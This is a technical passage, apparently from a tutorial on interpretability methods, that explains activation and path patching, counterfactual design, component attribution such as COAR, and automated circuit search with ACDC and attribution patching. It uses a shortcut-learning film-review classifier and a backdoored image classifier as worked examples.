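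Each label marks one path from input to output: x₃ goes through both layers, and x₀ skips both. If every label stands for the same input, this is the original network. But the researcher can give some paths the original input and others a counterfactual one. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. To test it, the researcher feeds the counterfactual input to all the other paths and checks whether the output changes.

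Their score compares two averages. One is the change in the output when only the supposedly unimportant paths take the counterfactual, and the other is the change when all paths do:

proportion explained = 1 − (change with unimportant paths replaced) / (change with all paths replaced).

They take the size of the change on each example before averaging, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out.

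The researchers tried this on a well-known account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps predict "athan". The standard account is that one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. In a small two-layer model, a hypothesis containing only these paths explained 28.2 percent of what the two induction heads contributed. Letting the heads use somewhat more of the surrounding text raised the figure to 55.2 percent.

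To find what was still missing, the team looked at individual words where the hypothesis went wrong. One of the heads also promoted words that had already appeared, whatever came before them. Adding the paths for this brought the figure to 73.5 percent. I think the generalised method is most useful for exposing gaps like this one. The original account of induction was true, and a researcher who had stopped after finding the expected heads would have had no reason to doubt that it was nearly complete.

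### Noising and denoising

In the invented example, the researcher copied activations from the neutral version into the run on the planted name, but could just as easily have copied them the other way. The literature calls an input that shows the behaviour "clean" and its counterfactual "corrupted". Noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which components the behaviour needs. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which components are enough to restore the behaviour. These terms fit the film reviews badly because the behaviour under study is a mistake, so the "clean" review is the one the classifier gets wrong.

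Noising and denoising can identify different heads, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit in which heads A and B both feed a third component, C. Suppose C reacts to the name only when both A and B carry its signal. Noising either head removes the effect, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B still has its neutral value. Now suppose that either head is enough to trigger C. Denoising then identifies both heads, but noising identifies neither, because the other head still triggers C. In transformers, the first arrangement occurs when a later head depends on an earlier one, and the second when a network has backup heads.

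Denoising also tends to find only the end of a route. A late head's clean value already reflects what the earlier components did, so restoring it may bring the mistake back in full even though those components still have their neutral values. A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a set of components that together carry the signal at some stage, but not the whole circuit.

An auditor who hopes to remove the shortcut by disabling heads needs noising, which shows whether the mistake persists without them. Denoising shows which heads could cause the mistake by themselves.

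In both directions, a patch that merely damages the network may push the margin towards zero, because a broken classifier favours neither class. In the invented example, moving from −1.0 to zero would count as an effect of 50 percent, even though we had learned nothing about the name. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the scores of the individual answers as well as their difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends control experiments that patch in unrelated activations. For the film reviews, this could mean inserting the head's output from a different review with a neutral name. If this moves the margin as far as the matched version does, the effect isn't specific to the name.

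Measuring the probability instead of the margin doesn't solve this, and it can hide heads that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda found that probability missed one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name. The correct name already had a probability of about 0.03 in their corrupted runs, so a head could barely lower it further.

### Designing a counterfactual for a classifier

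Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between two inputs, so most of the skill is in choosing that difference. First, the two texts should have the same number of tokens. If the neutral name is one token longer than the planted one, every later word shifts by one position, and the researcher patches the activation for one word into the position of another. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only single-token names. Eshuijs and colleagues drew random names from a large list until the length matched.

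When texts cannot be aligned, the researcher can restrict patching to the position where the classifier makes its prediction, which both texts have. This is enough to find the late heads that influence the verdict, but not to trace what happens at individual words. The other option, which Zhang and Nanda regard as a fallback, is to keep the text and add random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Their results on GPT-2 small show why they prefer replacing words. The model's copying heads normally give the correct name 58 percent of their attention, but with noise on the repeated name, they gave the two names 26 and 21 percent. Restoring the heads that steer the copying heads recovered the full margin when the researchers had replaced the name, but only about half of it when they had added noise. The noise had apparently disrupted parts of the mechanism unrelated to the missing information.

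The second requirement is to change only one property. Eshuijs and colleagues matched gender as well as length because swapping a man's name for a woman's would also change which pronouns fit the review, and patching would also identify components that respond to that change. The table shows how different changes to the same film review would lead patching to identify different components.

| Change to the review | What stays the same | What patching can find |
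|---|---|---|
| Planted name becomes a neutral name | Opinion, gender, length | Components that respond to the planted name |
| Planted name becomes the name tied to the other class | Opinion, presence of a planted name | Components that tell the two names apart, but not those that react to both in the same way |
| Praise becomes criticism | The name | Components that respond to sentiment |
| The review becomes an unrelated one | Only the prompt around it | Almost any component in use, with little indication of what it responds to |

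Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring, because these narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, because a single kind of change tests it only weakly.

The network should also perform well on both the original and counterfactual inputs. Mueller and colleagues generally require this, and they fix in advance which counterfactual goes with each input. For a classifier, checking every pair before patching is worthwhile. If the classifier labels a review negative with either name, and by about the same margin, the name made little difference and there is almost nothing to trace. Leaving out such pairs is reasonable, but any circuit then applies only to the remaining reviews.

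### Classes without a natural minimal pair

A name is easy to swap, but toxicity is much harder because it can come from a single slur, a comment's tone or target, or a combination of individually harmless words. Removing it often means rewriting most of the comment.

One option is to use existing pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for reward models (networks that score answers by how much people would like them), takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt as its two inputs. When the training data comes in such pairs, no new ones are needed. But two answers usually differ in length, wording and content as well as quality, and patching cannot separate the effects of these differences.

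Another option is to have a language model write the pairs. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, a 2024 study of fairness, used a model to write five non-toxic continuations for each toxic one, all from the same opening words. These were training data, but the same method could supply counterfactuals for patching, as long as someone checks the results. The checks could follow *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which judges rewrites by whether they reach the target class, how close they stay to the original, and whether they read as plausible text. It also distinguishes methods that generate a new text from those that find and replace the offending words. Replacement is better for patching because it leaves most positions aligned.

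In most cases, it is better to build counterfactuals for specific parts of a toxic comment than for toxicity as a whole. A researcher can replace a slur with a neutral noun of the same length to trace the response to the word. To trace the response to context, they can keep the slur and change the words around it so that the writer is reporting an insult, not making one. If the first kind of pair produces a large gap in the margin and the second produces almost none, the researcher can conclude before patching anything that the classifier is probably a detector of bad words.

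It is also possible to vary two properties together. Wang and colleagues did this to find out what the steering heads in GPT-2 small pass on about the repeated name. The heads could be passing on the name itself or its position in the sentence. The researchers built six sets of sentences in which each signal was either correct or reversed, or, for the name, random. They then patched the heads' outputs from each set. The resulting margin was close to

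2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The average error was 7 percent of the original margin. Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. A similar design for toxicity would cross the slur with its context, and show whether a head responds to one, the other or both.

Even carefully constructed pairs will have some unwanted differences, but a balanced dataset can cancel them out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Some components will favour whichever animal has the more common name. If half the questions ask which is smaller, this preference helps as often as it hurts, so it disappears from the average. Similarly, if toxic comments tend to be shorter than their rewrites, a researcher can add pairs in which the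 toxic comment is longer. But averaging also hides real effects that point in opposite directions, so it is important to look at individual pairs too.

### How the counterfactual decides which circuit appears

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the way the input is corrupted. They used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N, and looked for the attention heads that use the value of N. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 (in layers 5 and 6, counting from zero) appeared to matter when N was corrupted with random noise, but hardly stood out when N was replaced with a different number.

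This is probably because these heads help the model recognise that N is a number at all. Noise destroys that information, but substituting a different number preserves it. The model normally continued with a number 88.1 percent of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5 percent, while patching the head with its value for another number left it at 88.0 percent. Both experiments were sound, but only the second addressed the researchers' question.

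The choice of word to change matters just as much. Zhang and Nanda first changed the second mention of the repeated name in Wang and colleagues' sentences, and ordinary activation patching detected only one of the three copying heads that write the answer. When they changed the first mention and the other name instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

Circuits can differ, however, even when the network works the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, had five language models copy sequences of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search produced 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens looked different from those for common ones. But circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered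 at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search itself.

Their remedy also applies to classifiers. If two counterfactuals lead to different circuits, the researcher can run each circuit on the other's inputs. Suppose one set of film reviews has the planted name in the first sentence and another has it in the last, and path patching finds different heads for each set. If each circuit reproduces the name's effect in both sets, the heads are probably interchangeable parts of one mechanism. If each works only on its own set, the classifier may have learned the shortcut twice, and disabling one circuit's heads would leave the other circuit intact.

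## Component attribution: scoring every part of the model

Path patching requires the researcher to decide at every step which heads to follow next. Component attribution postpones those decisions by first scoring every component's effect on one prediction. This gives the researcher a ranked list of components before they form any theory about the route through the model.

### Direct logit attribution

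The simplest score is a component's own term in the sum that makes up the margin. If component i added cᵢ at the position where the classifier makes its prediction, its score is

score(i) = cᵢ · (w_A − w_B),

the projection of its output onto the difference between the two class vectors. This is direct logit attribution. It takes a single run of the network and needs no counterfactual input.

Averaging the scores over many inputs can also show what a head does. The network studied in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) places digits in a grid. One of its heads lowered a digit's score throughout any column that already contained that digit, and slightly raised the digit's score in the other columns of the same block.

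The first difficulty is normalisation. Let s be the final vector, σ the scale that the network divides it by, and w the difference between the class vectors, with the normalisation's fixed weights folded in. The margin is s · w / σ. Removing component i changes the scale as well as the sum, so if the new scale is σ′, the margin falls by

cᵢ · w / σ + (s − cᵢ) · w · (1/σ − 1/σ′).

Direct logit attribution keeps only the first term. The second term grows with the margin from the rest of the network, so the error from dropping it should be smaller on a borderline review than on one classified with high confidence.

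The error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares the scores with true direct effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small, and the average error was 49 percent of the average effect. In a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the two matched exactly. Wang and colleagues found that corrections for normalisation barely mattered, but they measured the difference between the logits of two names. The 49 percent is for the logit of a single token, which is often much further from zero than a difference between two logits, and this probably explains some of the disagreement. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) includes a similar check on neurons in a late MLP block. Projection and path patching gave the same pattern with different magnitudes, which suggests that the ranking of the scores is more reliable than their sizes.

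BERT-style classifiers add a second difficulty, because they usually have a nonlinear layer between the final vector and the class scores. With a tanh layer, the margin is

u · tanh(Px + b),

where P and b belong to the extra layer and u is the difference between the two classes' weights after it. The tanh function flattens out near 1, so the margin no longer splits into one share per component. Suppose two components each add 1.5 to the input of one hidden unit, and that unit alone sets the margin. With both present, the margin is tanh(3) = 0.995. Without one of them, it is tanh(1.5) = 0.905, and without either it is zero. Each component seems to be worth 0.09 on its own, although together they are worth almost 1. A researcher can still project each component onto the hidden units' inputs, but has to ablate it to learn what it does to the margin.

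The third difficulty is that these scores measure only direct contributions, so in the film-review classifier they would not reveal the early MLP blocks that feed the late heads.

A component can also score high without being important to the model's performance. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studies heads that help language models find a fact in a long text. Performance fell steeply when the researchers ablated the heads that contributed to the answer mainly from the position of the fact. Ablating other heads that made equally large contributions from elsewhere in the text did no more harm than ablating random heads.

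### Leaving out one component at a time

Ablation captures the indirect effects that projection misses, because it changes what later components receive. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each component's output by a switch, which is 1 if the component is intact and 0 if it is ablated. A component's leave-one-out score is how much the margin falls when only its switch is 0. Scoring the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small takes 156 runs, plus one with everything intact.

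This method works poorly when components are redundant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. The margin of 2.57 changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The same thing seems to happen in classifiers. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ranked a classifier's heads by their projections and ablated the top six for each class. Ablating one class's heads lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.009, and ablating the other's lowered it by only 0.015. The researchers suspect that the network is larger than its task requires and has more heads than it needs.

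### COAR: a regression over random ablations

One response is to ablate many components at once, in many random combinations, and then work out how much each one mattered. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) developed this into COAR (component attribution via regression) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For a single input, the method has two steps.

1. Choose a random set S containing a fixed fraction α of the components. Ablate them, run the network, and record the margin f(S). Repeat this m times.
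2. Fit a linear model to the results. If kᵢ is 1 when component i is intact and 0 when it is ablated, the model is

   f(S) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ kᵢ,

   and the regression chooses b and the wᵢ to minimise the sum of squared errors over the m sets.

The coefficient wᵢ is component i's score. Shah and colleagues measure the margin as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is negative when the model misclassifies the input. They usually ablate a component by setting its weights to zero.

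An invented example with three components shows what the regression does. Suppose that in the film-review classifier, heads A and B both respond to the planted name, and either is enough to add 2 to the margin towards "negative". An MLP block adds 1 regardless of the heads. There are eight ways to ablate these components:

| Components left intact | True margin | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and the MLP block | 3 | 3.5 |
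| A and B | 2 | 2.5 |
| A and the MLP block | 3 | 2.5 |
| B and the MLP block | 3 | 2.5 |
| A only | 2 | 1.5 |
| B only | 2 | 1.5 |
| The MLP block only | 1 | 1.5 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out gives both heads a score of zero, since removing either from the intact network changes nothing. The regression instead compares the average margin over the four rows that include A, which is 2.5, with the average over the four that don't, which is 1.5, so A's score is 1. B and the MLP block also get 1, and b is 0.5. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.87, even though the linear model is off by half a point in every row.

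The example also shows that two components can get the same score even though they behave differently. The MLP block always has an effect of 1, while A has an effect of 2 when B is absent and no effect when B is present.

How far the regression improves on leave-one-out depends on the ablation fraction. If each component is ablated independently with probability α, ablating A matters only when B is also ablated, so A's score is 2α. The table corresponds to α = 0.5. At α = 0.05, which is closer to what Shah and colleagues use, A would score only 0.1 and could easily be overlooked.

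Because they draw sets of a fixed size, the number of intact components is always the same, so adding a constant to every score and lowering b to compensate leaves all the predictions unchanged. The ranking is still meaningful, but a score of zero has no special meaning unless the sets vary in size.

### How well the scores predict ablations

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, which are standard collections of labelled images. Two are convolutional networks (ResNets), whose components are filters. The third is a vision transformer, where they treated each row of a weight matrix as a component, a much finer division than attention heads.

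| Classifier | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablated subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

These counts are per image, so explaining one ResNet-50 prediction takes 100,000 runs of the network. The researchers then ablated new random subsets and compared the true margins with the predicted ones. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the alternatives. The alternatives also included gradient-based estimates, which require much less computation.

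Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation that the scores account for, about 42 percent for COAR and 12 percent for leave-one-out. COAR does much better but still leaves more than half the variation unexplained. The test also suits COAR, which learned from random subsets of the same size as those in the test, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a component from an otherwise intact network. COAR still led when the test subsets were other sizes. On ResNet-18, its correlation was 0.74 when the researchers ablated 10 percent of the filters, as in training, and 0.68 when they ablated 15 percent.

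COAR doesn't always need so many runs. Using a fifth of the subsets lowered the ResNet-18 correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65. On ResNet-50, a fifth is 20,000 subsets, and COAR's scores were still more accurate than those from leave-one-out, which needs 22,720 runs, one for each filter.

The method also worked on a fine-tuned classifier for chest X-rays. The researchers used the logit for an enlarged heart instead of the margin, and the scores reached a correlation of 0.7.

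An appendix applies COAR to two language models. For GPT-2, the researchers predicted the average margin of the correct next token in short children's stories. They divided the network into 64,512 weight vectors and ablated 200,000 subsets, each containing 2.5 percent of the vectors. The correlation was 0.85. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the task was to read a passage and answer a yes-or-no question. The researchers used 55,552 components, each a block of ten weight vectors, and 100,000 subsets. The correlation was 0.66. The Phi-2 experiment is closer to the case of a classifier that answers with label tokens, although nobody had fine-tuned Phi-2 for the task.

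### Why a linear model works on a nonlinear network

It is surprising that adding up fixed scores predicts anything, since every layer of these networks is nonlinear. Gong and colleagues use a decomposition that helps to explain it. The damage from removing a set of components can always be written as a sum of individual effects, pair effects, and effects of larger groups. If Iᵢ is the damage from removing component i alone, the pair effect is

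Iᵢⱼ = (damage from removing both) − Iᵢ − Iⱼ.

For heads A and B in the example, the individual effects are 0 and the pair effect is 2. If a network has only individual and pair effects, and the researcher ablates each component independently with probability α, the best linear score works out as

wᵢ = Iᵢ + α Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ.

So each component's regression score includes its average interaction with the other components. The prediction errs only because this average stays the same whichever partners are missing. The error from one pair has a variance of α²(1 − α)² Iᵢⱼ², while a component's own term has a variance of α(1 − α) wᵢ². At α = 5 percent, an interaction therefore causes less than a twentieth as much variance as a single effect of the same size. But a large network has far more pairs than components, so the linear model works well only if most interactions are weak.

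Gentler ablation should similarly help by keeping the network closer to its normal state. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the selected filters in ResNet-18 instead of removing them, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1 and 40 percent.

The scores are therefore local. Each describes a component's average effect in a slightly ablated network, and the researcher chooses how much to ablate. On ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5 percent of the filters missing predicted small ablations better than scores fitted with 10 percent missing, which were better at predicting larger ones.

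### Editing a classifier with its scores

If the scores predict what ablation does, they should also show which components to ablate to correct a fault. Shah and colleagues call this procedure COAR-Edit. It needs a set of target inputs T, where the classifier should change, and a set of reference inputs R, where it should not. For each component, they compare the average score on the two sets:

τᵢ = (μᵢ(T) − μᵢ(R)) / √(σᵢ²(T)/|T| + σᵢ²(R)/|R|).

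Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the component's scores over a set, and |T| and |R| are the numbers of target and reference inputs. A very negative τᵢ means that the component lowers the correct-class margin much more on the targets than on the references. The method therefore ablates the k components with the lowest values, without further training.

The backdoor experiment most closely resembles the planted actor's name. The researchers added a small blue square to half of the airplane images in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. The network classified 89 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 37 percent when they added the square, because it then tended to answer "airplane". They computed scores for ten images with and without the square and ablated 25 filters, about 1 percent of the total. Accuracy rose to 84 percent on images with the square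 and changed by at most one percentage point on images without it.

A second test used classifiers that had learned shortcuts by themselves. In the Waterbirds data, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on this data was right 87 percent of the time overall, but only 64 percent of the time on its worst group. Ablating 210 of its 22,720 filters raised worst-group accuracy to 83 percent without lowering average accuracy. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the training data. Ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst group, blond men, from 47 to 85 percent, but overall test accuracy fell by 5 percent.

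These are large improvements from at most 20 training images per group, and they hold on images that weren't used to choose the filters. This is good evidence that a few components are responsible for much of each shortcut. But the researchers already knew what the shortcuts were. They needed images with and without the blue square, and for the birds and faces they chose how many filters to ablate by checking the worst group's accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

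Other edits are weaker evidence of why the classifier behaves as it does. Ablating three filters changed one ImageNet prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen", and ablating eight lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent. The model has 22,720 filters, so some small set will probably change the prediction for any given image, whether or not those filters caused the original mistake. Shah and colleagues also cite Hase and colleagues' 2023 finding that locating a fact in a language model does not necessarily help with editing it. COAR-Edit has an advantage here because its scores estimate the effects of ablation, which is how it edits the model.

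The scores may also help an auditor who does not yet suspect a particular shortcut. Each input has its own list of scores, and Shah and colleagues looked for the CelebA photographs with the most similar lists. The matches shared backgrounds, hair colours or accessories, and in one case showed the same person. An auditor of the film-review classifier could group misclassified reviews by the similarity of their scores and look for what each group has in common. If one group shared an actor, the auditor would have a hypothesis to test with patching. However, the CelebA result is only a handful of examples, and nobody seems to have tried this on text.

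### Successors and the problem of interactions

Several later methods apply the same idea to attention heads. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied ten models that answer questions about images. Ablating single heads revealed little. In 80 percent of cases in one model, no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the logit difference. Ablating random groups of heads and fitting a linear regression worked much better. In every model, the regression explained over 77 percent of the variation on average. The higher figure may be partly due to the narrower intervention, which blocked only what the heads read from the image.

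Kim and colleagues also tested their ranking in two directions. Restoring a fairly small number of top heads recovered 80 percent of the normal score. The reverse test, ablating the top heads in an otherwise intact network, is the relevant one for disabling a shortcut. It took many more heads to bring the score below 20 percent this way, and the gap widened in larger models.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reduces the number of runs by assuming that only a few heads matter. It uses a regression that favours mostly zero scores, and needed only 300 evaluations to search the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for those important to arithmetic problems. But the method finds heads for a whole task, whereas COAR explains a single prediction.

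That method's developers consider interactions unnecessary for their purpose. *ProxySPEX* (2025) argues for including them. Its method estimates the effects of groups of heads as well as individual ones, and on a test of American history it chose better heads to keep than a linear regression did. Interactions also accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers. The two positions are compatible because a linear model may find the most important heads and still predict the effect of removing several at once badly.

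Another option is to fit a nonlinear model. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) fitted one to classifiers of particle jets, the sprays of particles that follow a collision, and used it to measure interactions between pairs and triples of particles. They perturbed the input particles rather than parts of the network, so their method is similar to COAR but does not score the network's components. Even this flexible model typically left 12 to 15 percent of the variation unexplained in a standard eight-block transformer.

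Backups are the hardest components to score. Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup does nothing in the intact network, measuring each component separately there can fail to distinguish it from an irrelevant one, whatever is measured. Random ablation can tell them apart in principle but rarely does in practice. If a backup acts only when three particular heads are missing, and each is missing in 5 percent of runs, all three are missing in about one run in 8,000. At that rate, the 100,000 subsets used for ResNet-50 would include this combination only about a dozen times.

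An alternative to ordinary leave-one-out ablation is to remove the known main heads first and then measure how much each remaining head's ablation effect grows. On GPT-2 small, this distinguished the eight known backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for leave-one-out. The researcher must already know the main heads, so the method can only help complete a circuit that has been partly identified.

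There may also be no single correct list of important components. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head in several Llama models an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to improve performance on a task. They did this twice, once with a slight push towards keeping heads and once towards removing them. A head helps if its gate stays open both times, interferes if its gate closes both times, and is irrelevant if its gate opens or closes with the push. Across ten repetitions with different random seeds, 84 percent of heads helped or interfered at least once. Yet in most models, fewer than 5 percent helped every time on grammar and common-sense questions. Different sets of heads can evidently do the same job, and a head's importance depends on which others the procedure keeps.

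### Scores without a route

Even perfect scores would not show how the components connect. Suppose an early MLP block recognises the actor's name and a late head carries the result to the verdict, adding 2 to the margin. Removing either one removes the whole effect, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 2. Two components that worked separately and each added 2 would get the same scores. The scores sum to 4 in both cases, but the true combined effect is 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

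A component with a large ablation effect but near-zero direct logit attribution must work mainly through later components. In the example, comparing the two scores would show that the MLP block is the earlier part of the chain, but not which head uses its output.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes scores for the connections between components. The researchers estimated how strongly each component influences later attention heads and, separately, later MLP blocks. They then tested these estimates by removing the component's contribution from the inputs of only one group at a time. In a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores ranked the resulting damage within each layer well, with correlations of 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP blocks. But these correlations are for a component's total influence on all later heads or all later MLP blocks, and the damage was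 measured on the prediction of ordinary text. To find out which head reads the actor's name from which MLP block, a researcher would still use path patching on the connections between the highest-scoring components.

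## The cost of circuit search and the approximations that reduce it

Exact patching requires a separate run of the network for each component on each pair of inputs. Patching k components on n pairs therefore takes about n × k runs, plus two per pair to store the original and counterfactual activations. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so testing all of them on 200 film reviews takes 31,200 patched runs. That is feasible for such a small model, but the number grows quickly for larger models or when connections are tested as well.

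### Counting connections and paths

Edges outnumber components because they can skip layers. In GPT-2 small, with layers numbered from zero, a head in layer l can use the embedding and the 13l components in earlier layers. An MLP block can also use the 12 heads in its own layer. Including the edges into the output layer, the total is 11,611 edges. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923, mainly because they give each head separate edges for its queries, keys and values.

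The table applies the simpler count to two other models, with 200 pairs of inputs for each. The last row is for a hypothetical model, because the developers of the most capable current models don't publish these figures.

| Model | Components | Runs to patch each component | Edges | Runs to patch each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) | 156 | 31,200 | 11,611 | 2.3 million |
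| Llama 2 7B (32 layers of 32 heads) | 1,056 | 211,200 | 543,281 | 109 million |
| Hypothetical large model (100 layers of 100 heads) | 10,100 | 2 million | 50.5 million | 10 billion |

Each run also takes more computation in a larger model. Llama 2 7B has nearly seven times as many components as GPT-2 small and about 56 times as many parameters, so patching every component takes nearly 400 times as much computation.

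A model has far more complete paths than edges. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a signal can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² routes from the embedding to the output, or about 95 quadrillion. Path patching is feasible only because the researcher works backwards and follows the few heads with large effects. Even so, Wang and colleagues' procedure takes two extra runs for each combination of sender and pair, so a round with 100 candidate senders and 200 pairs takes 40,000 runs.

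All these counts treat a component as one unit across the whole text. To find out at which word a component matters, the researcher has to test it separately at each token position. For one 200-token review, that takes 31,200 runs, as many as the whole 200-review experiment above. Conmy and colleagues avoided these extra runs when they studied how a small model completes Python documentation. An earlier manual analysis had found that one head does different jobs at two positions, but their output could not show this.

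### ACDC: automating the backward search

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), makes the decisions that a researcher would otherwise make in each round. It needs a graph of the network, a set of input pairs and a threshold τ. It starts with the full network as the circuit and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at the output and choose one incoming edge.
2. Replace the value on that edge with its counterfactual value. All the edges removed so far keep their counterfactual values too.
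3. Run the network and measure how far its output has moved from the original. If the edge adds less than τ to the distance, remove it permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing all the edges into a component, move back to the next component and repeat.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If G is the full network, H the current circuit and H′ the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

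D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ.

A search on GPT-2 small with 50 sentences took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres. By the simpler count of edges, the search required up to 580,000 sentence runs, but the processor handles many at once. Some larger searches, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, took several hours. ACDC still tests nearly every edge, so it mostly saves the researcher's time rather than computation.

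The results can be very good. GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On Wang and colleagues' sentences with two names, one search kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the manual circuit.

ACDC's quality depends heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the edges of the manual circuits from the rest. On the number task, the AUC was 0.85 with KL divergence but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, with the task's own measure of success. On a toy network that reverses lists, the AUC was 0.20 with counterfactual activations and 1.00 with zeros. But zeros did worse than counterfactuals on most of the language tasks, so an auditor can't safely use any one setting everywhere.

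ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely. When it maximised the margin on the two-name sentences, it never found these heads, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that are not in the manual circuit. In a classifier, ACDC could therefore miss a head that normally counteracts the shortcut.

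Redundancy causes a similar problem. If either of two heads is enough to change the verdict, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other still changes the verdict. Removing the second head would then have a large effect, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit includes only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determines which. Disabling only that head would leave the shortcut intact.

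### Attribution patching: one gradient for every component

The largest saving comes from estimating the effect of a patch without making it. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching for this in 2023. It relies on the gradient of the margin with respect to each activation. Let a be a component's output on the original input, a′ its output on the counterfactual, and m the margin. Then

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇ₐm.

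Running the model on each input gives a and a′. One backward pass, the procedure that training uses to compute gradients, gives ∇ₐm for every component at once. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary run, so 200 pairs take about as much as 800 runs. This is about a fortieth of the computation needed to patch every component in GPT-2 small exactly. The saving is greater in a larger model because the number of passes does not grow with the number of components.

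The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two activations, which can make its estimates badly wrong. Many BERT-style classifiers, for example, have a tanh layer. Suppose one hidden unit in that layer adds 2 tanh(z) to the margin towards "negative", and z is 3 with the planted name and 0 with the neutral one. The name's true effect through this unit is 2 tanh(3), or 1.99. But tanh is almost flat at z = 3, so the gradient there is only 0.02. Multiplying it by the change of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.06, and a researcher would discard the unit that carries nearly the whole shortcut. Using the gradient at the neutral version, which is 2, overestimates the effect as 6.

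### From components to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge from component u to component v the score

(u′ − u) · ∇ᵥm,

where u and u′ are the sender's two outputs and ∇ᵥm is the gradient at the receiver's input. The researcher ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k. Scoring the edges takes no more runs of the network than scoring the components, so on 200 pairs it replaces 2.3 million exact runs with the equivalent of 800.

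Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with known manual circuits. EAP recovered the circuits better on two, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. They also write that the number of runs ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. This overstates the difference between the methods, since ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

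The individual estimates were much less accurate. In the small Python model, EAP's scores explained only 27 percent of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues traced some of the worst errors to edges where the margin changes steeply at first and then levels off, so a straight-line estimate overshoots.

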